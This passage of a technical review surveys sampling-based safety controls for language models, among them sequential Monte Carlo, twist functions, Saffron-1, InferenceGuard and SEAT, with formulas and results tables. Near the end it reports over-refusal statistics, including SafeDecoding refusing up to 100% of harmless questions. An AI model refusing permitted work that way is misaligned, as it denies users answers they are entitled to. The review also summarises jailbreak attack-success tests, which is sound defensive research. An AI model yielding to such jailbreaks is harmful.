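| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
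| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

The entropic version beat ordinary particle filtering in six of the eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.6 problems out of 30. Giannone and colleagues describe the advantage as greatest with few particles, but their results for AIME 2024 do not support this. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and two or four particles, the entropic version solved 3% of the problems and ordinary particle filtering solved 6%. With 16 particles, the entropic version solved 20% and ordinary particle filtering solved 10%.

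With 32 particles and the same small model, ordinary particle filtering took 69% longer than best-of-32. The entropic version took 37% longer than ordinary particle filtering, or 53% longer with lookahead. Lookahead may still save computation overall, since eight particles with it did about as well on AIME 2024 as 32 without it. Tempering only corrects exaggerated differences between scores, so, as the researchers note, it does not help when the scorer is consistently wrong.

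*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) applies a similar idea without an external scorer. It uses the entropy of the model's own predictions, which is a noisier signal than a trained scorer's output. A brief drop in entropy could fill the whole population with copies of a flawed line of reasoning, so the method adjusts the weights before that happens. The older alternative, rejuvenation, randomly changes the copies so that they differ again, but the method does not use it because it requires a lot of extra computation.

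### How many particles are enough?

Golowich and colleagues proved a bound on the total variation distance between the output of SMC and the target distribution σ:

error ≤ √(H² · C · (1 + D) / N).

H is the number of steps and N is the number of particles. C is the action-level coverage, the largest factor by which the target raises the base model's probability of any next step. In the earlier example of sentences A and B, C is 1.8.

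D measures how wrong the twist is. At each step, the true and the estimated twist values define two distributions over unfinished texts, and D is the largest χ² divergence between them at any step. (This version omits the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues use.) The divergence at each step equals the average of ψ/ψ\* times the average of ψ\*/ψ, minus 1, with both averages taken over texts from the target. D is 0 if the twist is perfect, or wrong by the same factor for every text. It is 1 if, for example, the twist is correct for half of these texts and 5.8 times too high for the other half.

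For H = 50, C = 2 and D = 1, the bound is √(10,000/N), so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes a million particles. With 32 particles, the bound is 17.7, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 1. In the researchers' experiments, the measured divergences were far larger than the number of particles, and SMC still benefited from the twist. The theorem is more useful for showing what makes the task hard than for choosing N.

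The number of particles needed for a given guarantee grows with the square of H, so doubling the number of steps quadruples it. Resampling half as often can reduce this number. With 25 steps of twice the original length, the coverage could rise to 4, but the number of particles still falls to 500,000 if D stays the same. With five steps of ten times the original length, the coverage could reach 1,024, and the number of particles rises to about five million. Better proposals, such as letting the twist choose the next token, bring C closer to 1 if the twist is accurate, but they need either the base model's probability for every possible next token or extra draws. Golowich and colleagues tested an exact twist with 32 particles and 32-token texts, and found that sampling error rose with the average KL divergence per token between the target and the base model. They used this divergence as a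 stand-in for coverage.

A few extreme errors can make D enormous, so another version of the theorem treats them separately. Its error bound has an added term, the share of the target's unfinished texts that the twist badly underrates, which more particles do not reduce. If a twist scores a rare type of harmless answer as dangerous, the sampler could lose those answers and still satisfy the bound, however many particles it uses.

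### A perfect twist still needs several particles

Golowich and colleagues also show that SMC makes errors even with a perfect twist. In their example, the text is a string of fair coin flips, and each head doubles its weight, so under the target distribution each flip should be a head two thirds of the time. With two particles, half of the steps produce one head and one tail, and resampling picks the head with probability ⅔. In the other half, both flips are the same, so resampling has no effect, and both are heads in a quarter of all steps. The share of heads is therefore ½ · ⅔ + ¼ = 58.3%, instead of 66.7%.

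The error at each step shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of particles, but the errors add up over the text. To keep the total error small, N must grow at least as fast as √H, where H is the number of steps. This requirement is mild in practice. With 32 particles, the share of heads is 66.2%, and it takes about 10,000 steps before the number of missing heads is as large as the usual variation between strings.

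The error arises because each particle's chance of survival depends on what the others happened to draw. A variant called SMC-RS, for SMC with rejection sampling, removes this dependence:

1. Pick one of the current particles at random, with equal probability.
2. Extend it by one step drawn from the base model.
3. Accept the result with probability ψ(new text) / (η · ψ(old text)), the step-by-step rule described earlier.
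4. Repeat until there are N accepted particles, then move on to the next step.

In the coin example, with η = 4/3, the program accepts every head and half of the tails, which gives exactly two thirds heads even with a single particle. In general, the error is at most H · √(D/N), so it is zero when the twist is perfect. For H = 50 and D = 1, an error of 0.1 takes 250,000 particles. If D falls to 0.01, 2,500 are enough, while ordinary SMC would still need about 500,000 for the same guarantee. An accurate twist helps SMC-RS much more than ordinary SMC, although each SMC-RS step takes the extra draws mentioned earlier.

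However, SMC-RS still loses lineages because it picks parents at random with replacement at every step. Even with a perfect twist, they disappear as quickly as under independent draws with equal weights. The guarantee covers only one trajectory picked at random from the final population, so a program that scores all N for harm and keeps the best may still be choosing among versions of one plan.

Golowich and colleagues prove that no fixed number of particles is enough for texts of every length if the method is myopic, meaning that it chooses its particles at each step without using scores from later steps. For very long texts of H steps, log H / (4 · log log H) particles are too few, even with a coverage of 2 and a twist that is always within a factor of about 20 of the truth. In the cases they construct, evidence about a choice arrives late, so the particles must either all take the same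 branch before it arrives or split up and leave fewer for the next choice. The bound is weak in practice because it gives only 1.3 particles for a million steps. The number that myopic methods need lies somewhere between this bound and the much larger figures above, but nobody has determined where.

### Deleting text instead of copying it

VGB, the algorithm in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), instead builds a single text and sometimes deletes its latest token, or its latest block if it works in blocks. At each move, deleting has weight ψ(text so far), and adding token s has weight p0(s | text so far) · ψ(text so far + s). VGB picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. If the twist ψ rates the current text at 0.9 but its possible continuations at only 0.1 on average, VGB deletes 90% of the time. If the two ratings are equal,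 it deletes half the time.

Deleting corrects errors that would otherwise build up. In one of the researchers' examples, each letter is *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and any *c* makes the text unacceptable. The twist is right except that it overrates every acceptable text ending in *a* by, say, 10%. A program that only adds letters writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, and over 1,000 letters the excess is larger than normal random variation. VGB also writes *a* too often, but it deletes slightly more often after an *a* (51.2% of the time) than after a *b* (48.8%), and the two effects cancel. If VGB makes enough moves, its finished texts follow σ, even though the twist is wrong for unfinished ones.

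A program that can delete can also use evidence that arrives late. In another example, the twist shows the effect of each choice one step after the program makes it. Selecting one step at a time then gives the same output as the base model, but deletion lets the program go back and change the choice.

The main drawback is that the program is slow. Even with a perfect twist, about half of its moves are deletions, so it drifts back and forth. The number of moves grows roughly with H², so 50 steps take on the order of 2,500 moves, which the program has to make one after another. If the twist can be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the bound on the running time is 16 times as large. SMC needs only 50 rounds, and in each round it can extend all its particles in parallel.

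The two approaches are closely related. Golowich and colleagues proved that the texts VGB visits have the same distribution as the particles of an SMC variant in which each particle independently gets a random number of continuations. In tests on balanced brackets and Python test cases, Rohatgi and colleagues found that VGB matched the target distribution better than simpler sampling methods did, but they did not test it on harmful text.

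## How is a score for unfinished text learned, and at what cost?

The ideal twist value of an unfinished text is its average final potential, and the most direct way to estimate it is to generate some endings and score them. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes this approach for diffusion models of discrete data, where the program draws M completions from the current state and averages their potentials. A larger M improves the estimates and the steering, but the time grows in proportion to M.

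With 32 particles, 32 steps and M = 16 completions per estimate, a language model would have to generate about 16,000 completions, or as much text as 8,000 full answers, to return a single answer. The estimates would still be rough, with a standard error of 0.125 when the true value is 0.5. The alternative is to train a network to predict the average in one pass, which moves most of the computation from each answer to a training run beforehand.

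### Four ways to train a twist function

Zhao and colleagues compared four training methods, which differ in the text they learn from. The earlier example helps explain them. Sentences A and B are equally common openings, but A leads to a harmless ending 90% of the time and B 10% of the time.

FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) treats the task as classification. The base model finishes many texts, the harm scorer labels each ending, and a network learns to predict the label from the unfinished text. If the network predicts ψ, its loss is −log ψ when the ending is harmless and −log(1 − ψ) when it is harmful. For texts that open with A, the average loss is lowest at the ideal value, ψ = 0.9. The average squared error (φ − ψ)² is also lowest there, and it works for potentials above 1 as well.

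Every completed run supplies a training example at each of its tokens. But a single ending is a noisy measure of the average, so the network needs many endings. They must also come from the base model, because a network trained on endings from a more carefully prompted copy learns how often that copy ends well.

Soft Q-learning relies on a consistency rule: the ideal value of a text equals the average ideal value one token later. Its loss is the squared violation of this rule, measured in logarithms:

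(log Σ p0(s | text so far) · ψ(text so far + s) − log ψ(text so far))².

The sum runs over all possible next tokens s. For a finished text, the true φ replaces the sum. If the next tokens have an average value of 0.80 and the network's estimate for the current text is 0.70, the loss is 0.018, and training moves the estimate towards 0.80. The formula contains the base model's probabilities, so the training texts can come from any source. However, information about the ending reaches the beginning only one token at a time, through estimates that may be wrong.

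SIXO, a 2022 method by Lawson and co-authors, trains a classifier to tell whether an unfinished text came from the target distribution (a positive) or the base model (a negative). In the example, 90% of positives and 50% of negatives open with A. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, the correct odds that a text is a positive are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if it opens with A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it opens with B. These odds are the ideal twist values divided by Z, which is 0.5 here. Dividing by the same constant doesn't matter, because sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) compares particles only with each other.

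Zhao and colleagues' own method, contrastive twist learning (CTL), uses the same positives but draws its negatives from the current twist's distribution, which is proportional to p0 · ψ. Each update raises log ψ on the positives and lowers it on the negatives. If the twist starts out equal for A and B, 90% of the positives open with A but only half of the negatives do, so the push on log ψ is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for A and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for B. Both reach zero once 90% of the negatives also open with A.

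These updates minimise the divergence KL(σ ‖ πₜ) at every length t, where πₜ is the distribution the twist implies for texts of that length. This direction of the divergence penalises missing parts of the target. Zhao and colleagues chose it hoping that a twist with errors in its early steps would not discard texts that would have ended well.

SIXO and CTL both need samples from the target, which are what the program is supposed to produce. If acceptable texts are common enough, rejection sampling supplies these samples. Otherwise, the program uses the current twist to draw a batch of texts, weights each finished text using the true φ, and treats the weighted batch as approximate positive examples. Either way, each finished text provides a positive example at every prefix length.

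The network can be small. Zhao and colleagues first replaced only the last layer of the base model, which added almost no computation, but the twist was not flexible enough. A three-layer network on top of the base model's internal state generally worked well and still added little computation. A separate copy of the whole model roughly doubled the computation for generating text and was clearly better only on some tasks.

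### What Zhao and colleagues found

The 2024 experiments were small. In the earlier search for stories above a strict toxicity threshold, the story model always added ten tokens to the same opening, "Once upon a time, there was a". The trained twist greatly reduced the number of particles needed, but training it took a lot of compute.

Training the twist took 5,000 updates with 1,000 samples each, or five million samples. If rejection sampling takes 300,000 draws per story, five million draws would produce about 17 stories, so the twist saves computation only when someone wants more than that from this one prompt. Training also had no signal until the first story passed the threshold, which at this rate takes about 300 updates.

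Zhao and colleagues compared the training methods on three tasks with a smoother signal. In the first, φ was the classifier's probability that a 20-token story was toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium continued the words "I bought this", and the target was one-star reviews. In the third, infilling, the model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given ten-token ending.

They also tested two methods that train a generator q directly, without a twist. PPO minimises KL(q ‖ σ), and distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(σ ‖ q). Each cell below gives KL(q ‖ σ) and then KL(σ ‖ q). Lower is better for both.

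| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

CTL was the best of the four twist methods on the first two tasks, but DPG did about as well on toxic stories and was clearly the best at infilling. A divergence KL(σ ‖ q) of 4.9 means that a typical target text is about 130 times less probable under the generator than under the target. CTL's divergence of 8.9 corresponds to a factor of about 7,000.

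Zhao and colleagues attribute DPG's success to exact positive samples, which are easy to get in the infilling task. The base model writes 25 tokens, and the program treats the last ten as the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that ending. DPG needs only these positive samples, whereas CTL also needs negative samples, which it has to approximate.

Zhao and colleagues checked this explanation in a shorter training run on the toxic stories, using rejection sampling to collect exact positives. Replacing approximate samples with the same number of exact ones lowered KL(σ ‖ q) from 2.48 to 1.50 for DPG and from 3.22 to 2.68 for CTL. However, the exact samples took much longer to collect, and they did not help CTL on the reviews. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available, and CTL when they are not.

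Infilling was also the only task in which one network had to work for many target distributions, since each ending defines a different one. A safety control would need to do the same, because each prompt has its own target, but the toxicity twists were trained and tested on a single prompt.

Both toxicity tests steered the model towards toxic text, so they do not measure whether a learned twist makes a model safer. One sample also shows that a twist can steer the model towards harmless text that the classifier wrongly rates as toxic. In a test targeting very high toxicity, the model wrote a story about a girl who sucks her thumb, gets it stuck in her shoe and has to go to hospital. The classifier rated the story 88% likely to be toxic, probably because of words such as "suck" and "hurt". A twist trained with the same classifier to avoid toxicity would steer the model away from such stories.

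### Seeking harm and avoiding it

The ideal twist for seeking harm is the chance that an unfinished text will end harmfully, and the ideal twist for avoiding harm is 1 minus that chance. Learning one exactly would therefore mean learning the other. But when harm is rare, the two differ greatly in how much computation they can save and how accurate they need to be.

If a model causes harm once in 10,000 runs, collecting 1,000 harmful examples to train on takes about ten million runs. This may be worthwhile for someone looking for harm, because a perfect twist would find a harmful run every time instead of once in 10,000 attempts. When the goal is to avoid harm, rejection sampling with a perfect filter already needs only 1.0001 draws on average, so a perfect twist could save at most 0.01% of the generated text. Running even a small network at every token would probably use more compute than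 that would save.

The twist for avoiding harm would also have little effect. Its average over the base model's unfinished texts of any given length is 0.9999. At most 1% of these texts can have a harm risk of 1% or more, because otherwise the average risk would exceed 1 in 10,000. So the ideal value lies between 0.99 and 1 for at least 99% of them, and SMC would give nearly all particles about the same weight.

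SMC depends on ratios of twist values, so the same absolute error matters more when the value is small. An error of 0.001 that turns 0.9999 into 0.9989 changes a particle's weight by only 0.1%. In the harm-seeking twist, an error of the same size that turns 0.0001 into 0.0011 gives the particle 11 times the weight it should have.

Learning a twist becomes worthwhile when harmless completions are rare. If only one run in 1,000 is harmless, rejection sampling needs 1,000 runs per answer. Generating a million runs would provide about 1,000 harmless examples for training. If, with the resulting twist, 32 particles were enough to find a harmless answer, each answer would take 968 fewer runs. The savings would match the million runs used for training after about 1,030 answers, not counting the computation needed to run the twist.

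But a model this harmful also needs an extremely good filter. The filter described earlier misses 10% of harmful outputs and flags 5% of harmless ones, so 99% of the outputs it accepted from this model would be harmful. A twist trained on that filter's decisions would produce the same mixture, just with less computation.

The case for a twist is stronger in long runs where small risks add up. If each of 500 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, only 0.66% of complete runs stay harmless, and rejection sampling generates about 76,000 steps per accepted run. A program that detects each mistake immediately and redraws only that step needs about 505. That is about 150 times fewer steps, compared with about seven times fewer in the earlier 20-step example. But training a twist to recognise mistakes early requires many long runs.

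Searching for harmful outputs can also make a model safer if developers train the model on what the search finds. During ordinary reinforcement learning, a model produces bad outputs less and less often, so training rarely samples the remaining ones and has little direct effect on them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called RePULSe for this problem. RePULSe uses a modified form of CTL to train a second model that produces low-reward outputs, then lowers the probability of those outputs in the main model. The second model keeps learning as the main one changes, so it continues to find bad outputs that are still fairly probable.

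In a toy test, the small model DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with two tokens. With outputs this short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of a list of bad words, mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, but then only slightly. RePULSe reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update, so in this comparison it made half as many updates. The researchers also briefly tried a target with a strict reward threshold, which did worse. They think this may be because the second model learns nothing from a batch with no output below the threshold.

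### Moving the model towards the target

In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) address the same lack of signal by changing the base model in stages. They used the same story model and toxicity classifier as the 2024 experiments, and their potential was the classifier's probability raised to a power β. With β = 1, rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories, and the accepted stories had an average toxicity of 0.38. With β = 10, the average toxicity rose to 0.91, but rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of stories.

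Their method works as follows:

1. Train a twist for the current model with CTL.
2. Use the model and the twist to generate stories with SMC.
3. Train the model to imitate these stories.
4. Correct the potential, train a new twist for the new model, and return to step 2.

The correction is needed because the new model already favours toxic stories. Without it, the program would count the same preference twice. The new potential is

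φ_new(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / p_new(x).

If the new model writes a story 20 times as often as the original did, that story's potential falls by a factor of 20. The product p_new · φ_new still equals p0 · φ, so the target does not change.

The divergence KL(σ ‖ q) between the target and the twist-guided proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round and to 7.02 in the second. A typical target text was about 2,900 times less likely under the proposal than under the target at the start, and about 1,100 times less likely at the end. SMC made up for part of the remaining gap, and the later models needed fewer particles to reach a given level of toxicity. The stories were also closer to the target in toxicity and variety than those from DPO and GRPO, which train the model directly.

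This test steered towards toxicity as well. The method changes the model, which is a drawback for a safety control. The developer also has to keep the original model, because the correction uses its probabilities.

### How accurate does a twist have to be?

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* gives conditions under which an imperfect twist is good enough. It measures the twist's quality by its Bellman error ε, the extent to which the twist violates the consistency rule behind soft Q-learning. For every unfinished text, the twist value and the average value one step later may differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε. A second number, L, is the largest factor by which the value can rise or fall in a single step. To get within a total variation distance δ of the target after T steps, it is enough to use

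N = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

particles. For T = 50, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Bellman error ε | Sufficient number of particles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 |
| 0.002 | 29,000 |
| 0.02 | 5.4 million |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

With a fixed error ε per step, the number of particles grows exponentially with the length of the text. But if ε is at most 1/T, the factor (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) stays below e⁶, or about 400, at any length, and the number of particles grows only in proportion to T. A twist for longer texts must therefore be more accurate at each step.

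Some exponential growth in running time is unavoidable in the worst case. The paper proves that any sampler that works for every model and twist with Bellman error ε needs time at least on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For ε = 0.1, another 100 steps multiply this bound by about 575. For ε = 0.01, they roughly double it.

If the twist is very accurate, one trajectory is enough. When the twist guides the choice of every step, the total variation distance from the target is at most 2Tε, which is 0.1 for T = 50 steps and ε = 0.001. With a less accurate twist, the program can generate several complete trajectories in sequence, still using the twist to guide every step. After each one, it uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which compares the weights of the new and current trajectories, to decide whether to replace the current one. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes roughly twice as many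 trajectories, whereas the formula for SMC requires ten times as many particles.

These results are hard to apply to harm filters. A filter that gives harmful text a potential of exactly zero makes L infinite, so the theorem for SMC does not cover it. A potential of 0.001 does not help much, because if harm appears suddenly in the last step, the value may drop from nearly 1 to 0.001, making L about 1,000 and L⁶ about 10¹⁸. The conditions must also hold for every possible text, which nobody can check for a trained network.

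Soft Q-learning reduces the inconsistency between neighbouring steps, which the theory measures as ε. But small inconsistencies can compound. If each of 50 steps is off by 1% in the same direction, the first value is off by 64%. FUDGE avoids this by comparing every prediction directly with the final outcome, but its training examples are noisier.

A less accurate twist can be more useful. In the tests by Golowich and colleagues described earlier, twist error predicted SMC's sampling error but not its accuracy in mathematics, where sharper scores often led to more correct answers. For illustration, strong sharpening can turn values of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.9998 and 0.03, raising their ratio from 3 to 31. The improvement held when the final particle was picked at random, so a final best-of-n choice cannot explain it.

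A developer who wants a single acceptable answer therefore cannot choose between two twists just by comparing how well they match the target distribution. For a safety control, a more informative test would measure how often each twist leads to harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, ideally with a different scorer from the one used in training.

### When the model or the definition of harm changes

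The ideal twist depends on both the base model and the potential, so a change in either makes a trained twist out of date. A new definition of harm is easier to handle than a new base model, because the stored runs still come from the right model and the developer only has to rescore them and retrain the twist. But if the new definition covers something rare, the stored runs may contain few examples of it.

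Training a separate twist for each kind of harm does not solve this problem, because multiplying the twists does not generally give the chance of avoiding every harm. If a text has a 50% chance of avoiding one kind of harm and a 50% chance of avoiding another, the product is 25%, but the true chance of avoiding both could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how the two harms are related.

When the base model changes, stored runs no longer show how the current model would finish a text. In principle, the developer can weight each run by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, but these weights quickly become extreme. If the new model makes every token of a 500-token text 1% more probable, the weight of that text is about 145. Soft Q-learning can reuse old texts without such weights, but it has to recompute the base model's probabilities for them.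 An update can also cause problems for a small twist network that reads the model's internal state, because that state may change even where the model's behaviour stays the same.

An outdated twist, like any inaccurate one, leaves the target unchanged if SMC uses the current model and φ, but it wastes particles and can distort the result when there are few of them. A developer who updates a model often may be better off with rejection sampling, which needs only an up-to-date harm scorer. Estimating values from fresh completions also avoids retraining, but generating each answer then takes far more compute.

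## Have these methods reduced harmful text in tests?

Choosing among a model's samples has made harmful answers less common in several tests, most of them on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of this evidence concerns best-of-n and beam search. The clearest result for rejection sampling comes from the Redwood Research test described earlier, in which a strict filter removed nearly all injuries from story continuations. In the tests of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) on harmful text, researchers steered models towards toxicity, not away from it.

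### Best-of-n against tree search

*Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n with two methods that score unfinished text, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. The latter also explores some continuations that do not yet score well. The base model was Llama 3 8B, and the scorer was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier. Each harmful request came with a jailbreak that started the model's answer as if the model had already agreed to help. Every method used about as much computation as best-of-32 and wrote answers of at most 32 tokens. The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful on two sets of requests.

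| Method | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0 | 89.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5 | 79.4 |
| Beam search | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-32 | 28.5 | 58.2 |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5 | 40.9 |

Best-of-n beat both searches because it calls the scorer only once per answer. A scorer one eighth the size of the model uses about as much computation to read 100 tokens as the model uses to write 12. A search that scores several candidates at every step can therefore use more computation for scoring than for writing. When Qiu and colleagues raised the number of continuations beam search scored per text from two to four, harmful answers fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose 2.6-fold.

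Saffron-1 is a beam search with a scorer that needs less computation. A single pass through the scorer's network scores every possible next token, as in the twist functions of Zhao and colleagues. The researchers trained the network to imitate Llama Guard's scores on 4 million unfinished texts. Saffron-1 cut harmful answers to about 40% with a third of the computation the best alternative needed.

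The test has two important gaps. Qiu and colleagues show sample answers to harmful requests but do not measure refusals of legitimate ones. The test also cuts answers off at 32 tokens, so an answer that opens with a refusal counts as safe even if it would have gone on to give the harmful instructions.

The best-of-32 results also suggest that some requests are much more likely than others to produce harmful answers. Llama Guard appears to have both ranked and judged the answers. If so, best-of-32 fails only when all 32 samples are judged harmful. If every sample for every request in the first set had the same 66% chance of being judged harmful, that would happen for about two requests in a million, but it happened for 28.5% of them. For these requests, the model seldom or never wrote an acceptable opening, so a few more samples would have made little difference.

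### InferenceGuard and its safety budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer a budget for harm. A cost model assigns a cost cₜ to each new token, and their program, InferenceGuard, tracks how much of the budget is left:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ, with z₀ = d.

Here d is the full budget, which was 10 in the tests, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Without the discount, costs of 3, 5 and 4 would leave 7, then 2, then −2. Once the remaining budget is zero or less, the program gives the trajectory a very large penalty, however helpful the text is. An ordinary beam search that scores only the latest block ignores earlier costs.

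The search builds on the blockwise method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which draws K candidate blocks of M tokens, keeps the one a prefix scorer (a twist function) rates highest, and continues from there. A user waits only for the first block before seeing text, instead of waiting for K complete answers. But choosing the highest-rated candidate at every block can let scorer errors compound, as described earlier.

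InferenceGuard draws 128 candidate blocks of 32 tokens, keeps the best 32 blocks and repeats. In one version, a trained critic network predicts whether each trajectory will finish within budget and how helpful it will be. If no candidate appears safe, the program tries again and bans the failed candidates' tokens from the positions where they appeared. It does not use importance weights to correct for these bans, so its output does not follow the target distribution σ.

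In probability theory, "almost surely" means with probability 1. Here it means that every trajectory the policy can produce stays within the budget. A constraint on expected cost is weaker. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 100 in the other 10% has an expected cost of 10, so it satisfies an expected-cost limit of 10 but is not almost surely safe.

Suppose going over budget carries an infinite penalty. Any policy with a positive probability of going over budget then has an infinite expected penalty. So if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it never goes over budget.

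This guarantee has several conditions:

- Some policy must be able to stay within budget. For a chat model, a refusal would usually do.
- The program must find the best policy. A search over 128 candidates may not, and after its last retry InferenceGuard continues with the candidates it has, even if none looks safe.
- "Safe" means that the cost model's total stays within the budget. If the cost model overlooks some harm, the theorem does not cover it.
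- Costs must never be negative, so that harmless text cannot earn extra budget. The cost model in the tests does give negative values, with an average of −2.89 for one unmodified model. A cost of −8 followed by a cost of 15 would leave 3 of the original 10, although the second cost alone exceeds the budget.

Ji and colleagues tested the program on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, using Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has. Their budget-aware versions of best-of-n and beam search apply the same penalty to answers that exceed the budget. The table gives the percentage of answers within budget, the average helpfulness score and the time per answer.

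| Method | Alpaca: safe / helpfulness / time | Beaver: safe / helpfulness / time |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% / 6.15 / 1.1 s | 75.9% / 5.83 / 1.2 s |
| Best-of-200, with budget | 60.1% / 7.51 / 58 s | 97.8% / 9.01 / 58 s |
| Beam search, with budget | 58.9% / 8.29 / 39 s | 97.4% / 10.31 / 39 s |
| InferenceGuard, with critic | 91.0% / 6.81 / 71 s | 100% / 10.27 / 39 s |

With Alpaca, InferenceGuard reduced the share of answers over budget from 70.5% to 9.0%, and its answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the base model's. But it took about 65 times as long, and the theorem does not describe the actual program, since 9% of answers still went over budget. With the safety-trained Beaver, the simpler methods already kept more than 97% of answers within budget.

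The helpfulness scores matter because nonsense can score well on a cost model. ARGS, a method that chooses one token at a time, kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within the cost limit when the cost model guided it. Their average helpfulness score was 0.01, and the published samples are barely grammatical.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the weaker constraint, which limits expected harm. The method scores each answer by r − λc, where r is its helpfulness, c is its harm and λ is the weight given to harm. Suppose a harmful answer has r = 5 and c = 3, and a harmless one has r = 2 and c = 0. The harmless answer always scores 2, while the harmful one scores 3.5 when λ is 0.5 and −1 when λ is 2. Under the ideal target distribution, raising λ never raises expected harm, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find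 the λ that just meets the limit.

Of the sampling and decoding methods tested with this score, best-of-n gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, and came close to models retrained for the same purpose. But the limit applies to an average over prompts, so a model can meet it while always answering a few prompts harmfully. Because best-of-n does not sample from the ideal target distribution, its expected cost may also differ from the limit used to set λ.

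### SEAT and the role of refusals

SEAT, the method of Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, combines a search with a rule for refusing. It grows four branches in parallel and uses the Saffron-1 network to score possible next tokens. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and s(v) is its estimated safety between 0 and 1, the risk at step t is

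Uₜ = Σ p(v) · (1 − s(v)),

summed over the likely next tokens. SEAT smooths this risk over the text:

Rₜ = 0.8 · Rₜ₋₁ + 0.2 · Uₜ.

If the accumulated risk is 0.20 and the next step has a risk of 0.65, the total rises only to 0.29. After five such steps it reaches 0.50. A single alarming word therefore has little effect unless others follow it. SEAT converts each branch's accumulated risk into a safety score, partly by comparing it with the risk of the other branches. If all four scores fall below 0.75 at the same step, SEAT refuses. Otherwise, it returns the safest branch.

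The average risk per step was 0.72 on 200 harmful prompts and 0.43 on 200 harmless ones. The harmless prompts had the higher risk at 37% of steps before smoothing and at 10% after it. Tan and colleagues also prove a bound on how often attacks succeed for a given rate of false refusals, but it is uninformative at these settings. For a false-refusal rate of 5%, it requires a risk threshold above 1, and the risk can never be that high.

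One test compared SEAT with other searches under four published jailbreak methods. Every search used the Saffron-1 network as its scorer. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the four methods.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 93% | 29.5% |
| Best-of-4 | 81.5% | 22.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, 4 branches | 78.5% | 20% |
| Saffron-1, 4 branches | 82% | 26% |
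| SEAT, 1 branch | 0% | 1.5% |
| SEAT, 4 branches | 1.5% | 4.5% |

SEAT's large advantage comes mainly from refusing to answer. Almost no attack succeeded even when SEAT had only one branch and so could not choose between candidates. When Tan and colleagues removed both the refusal rule and the smoothing, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 73% of the time. The other methods in the table always return an answer, so the comparison does not show that SEAT is better at choosing between candidates. A fairer test would let best-of-4 refuse when its highest score is too low.

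The extra branches mostly help with legitimate requests. SEAT refuses only if every branch looks dangerous, so adding branches reduces false refusals but sometimes lets a few more attacks succeed. It is somewhat unclear how the branches differ. In the paper's text, each branch samples its tokens from the model, but in the pseudocode each branch always takes the safest of the likely tokens, which would make all four branches identical.

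Tan and colleagues measured false refusals with XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. With SEAT, Vicuna refused 3% of the XSTest questions and 9% of the OR-Bench questions, and Llama 2 refused 10% and 26%. With SafeDecoding, an earlier defence that blocked attacks about equally well, Vicuna refused 62% and 100%. The paper does not give refusal rates for the undefended models, so we cannot tell how many refusals SEAT added. The researchers also identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", which misses vague answers that avoid the question.

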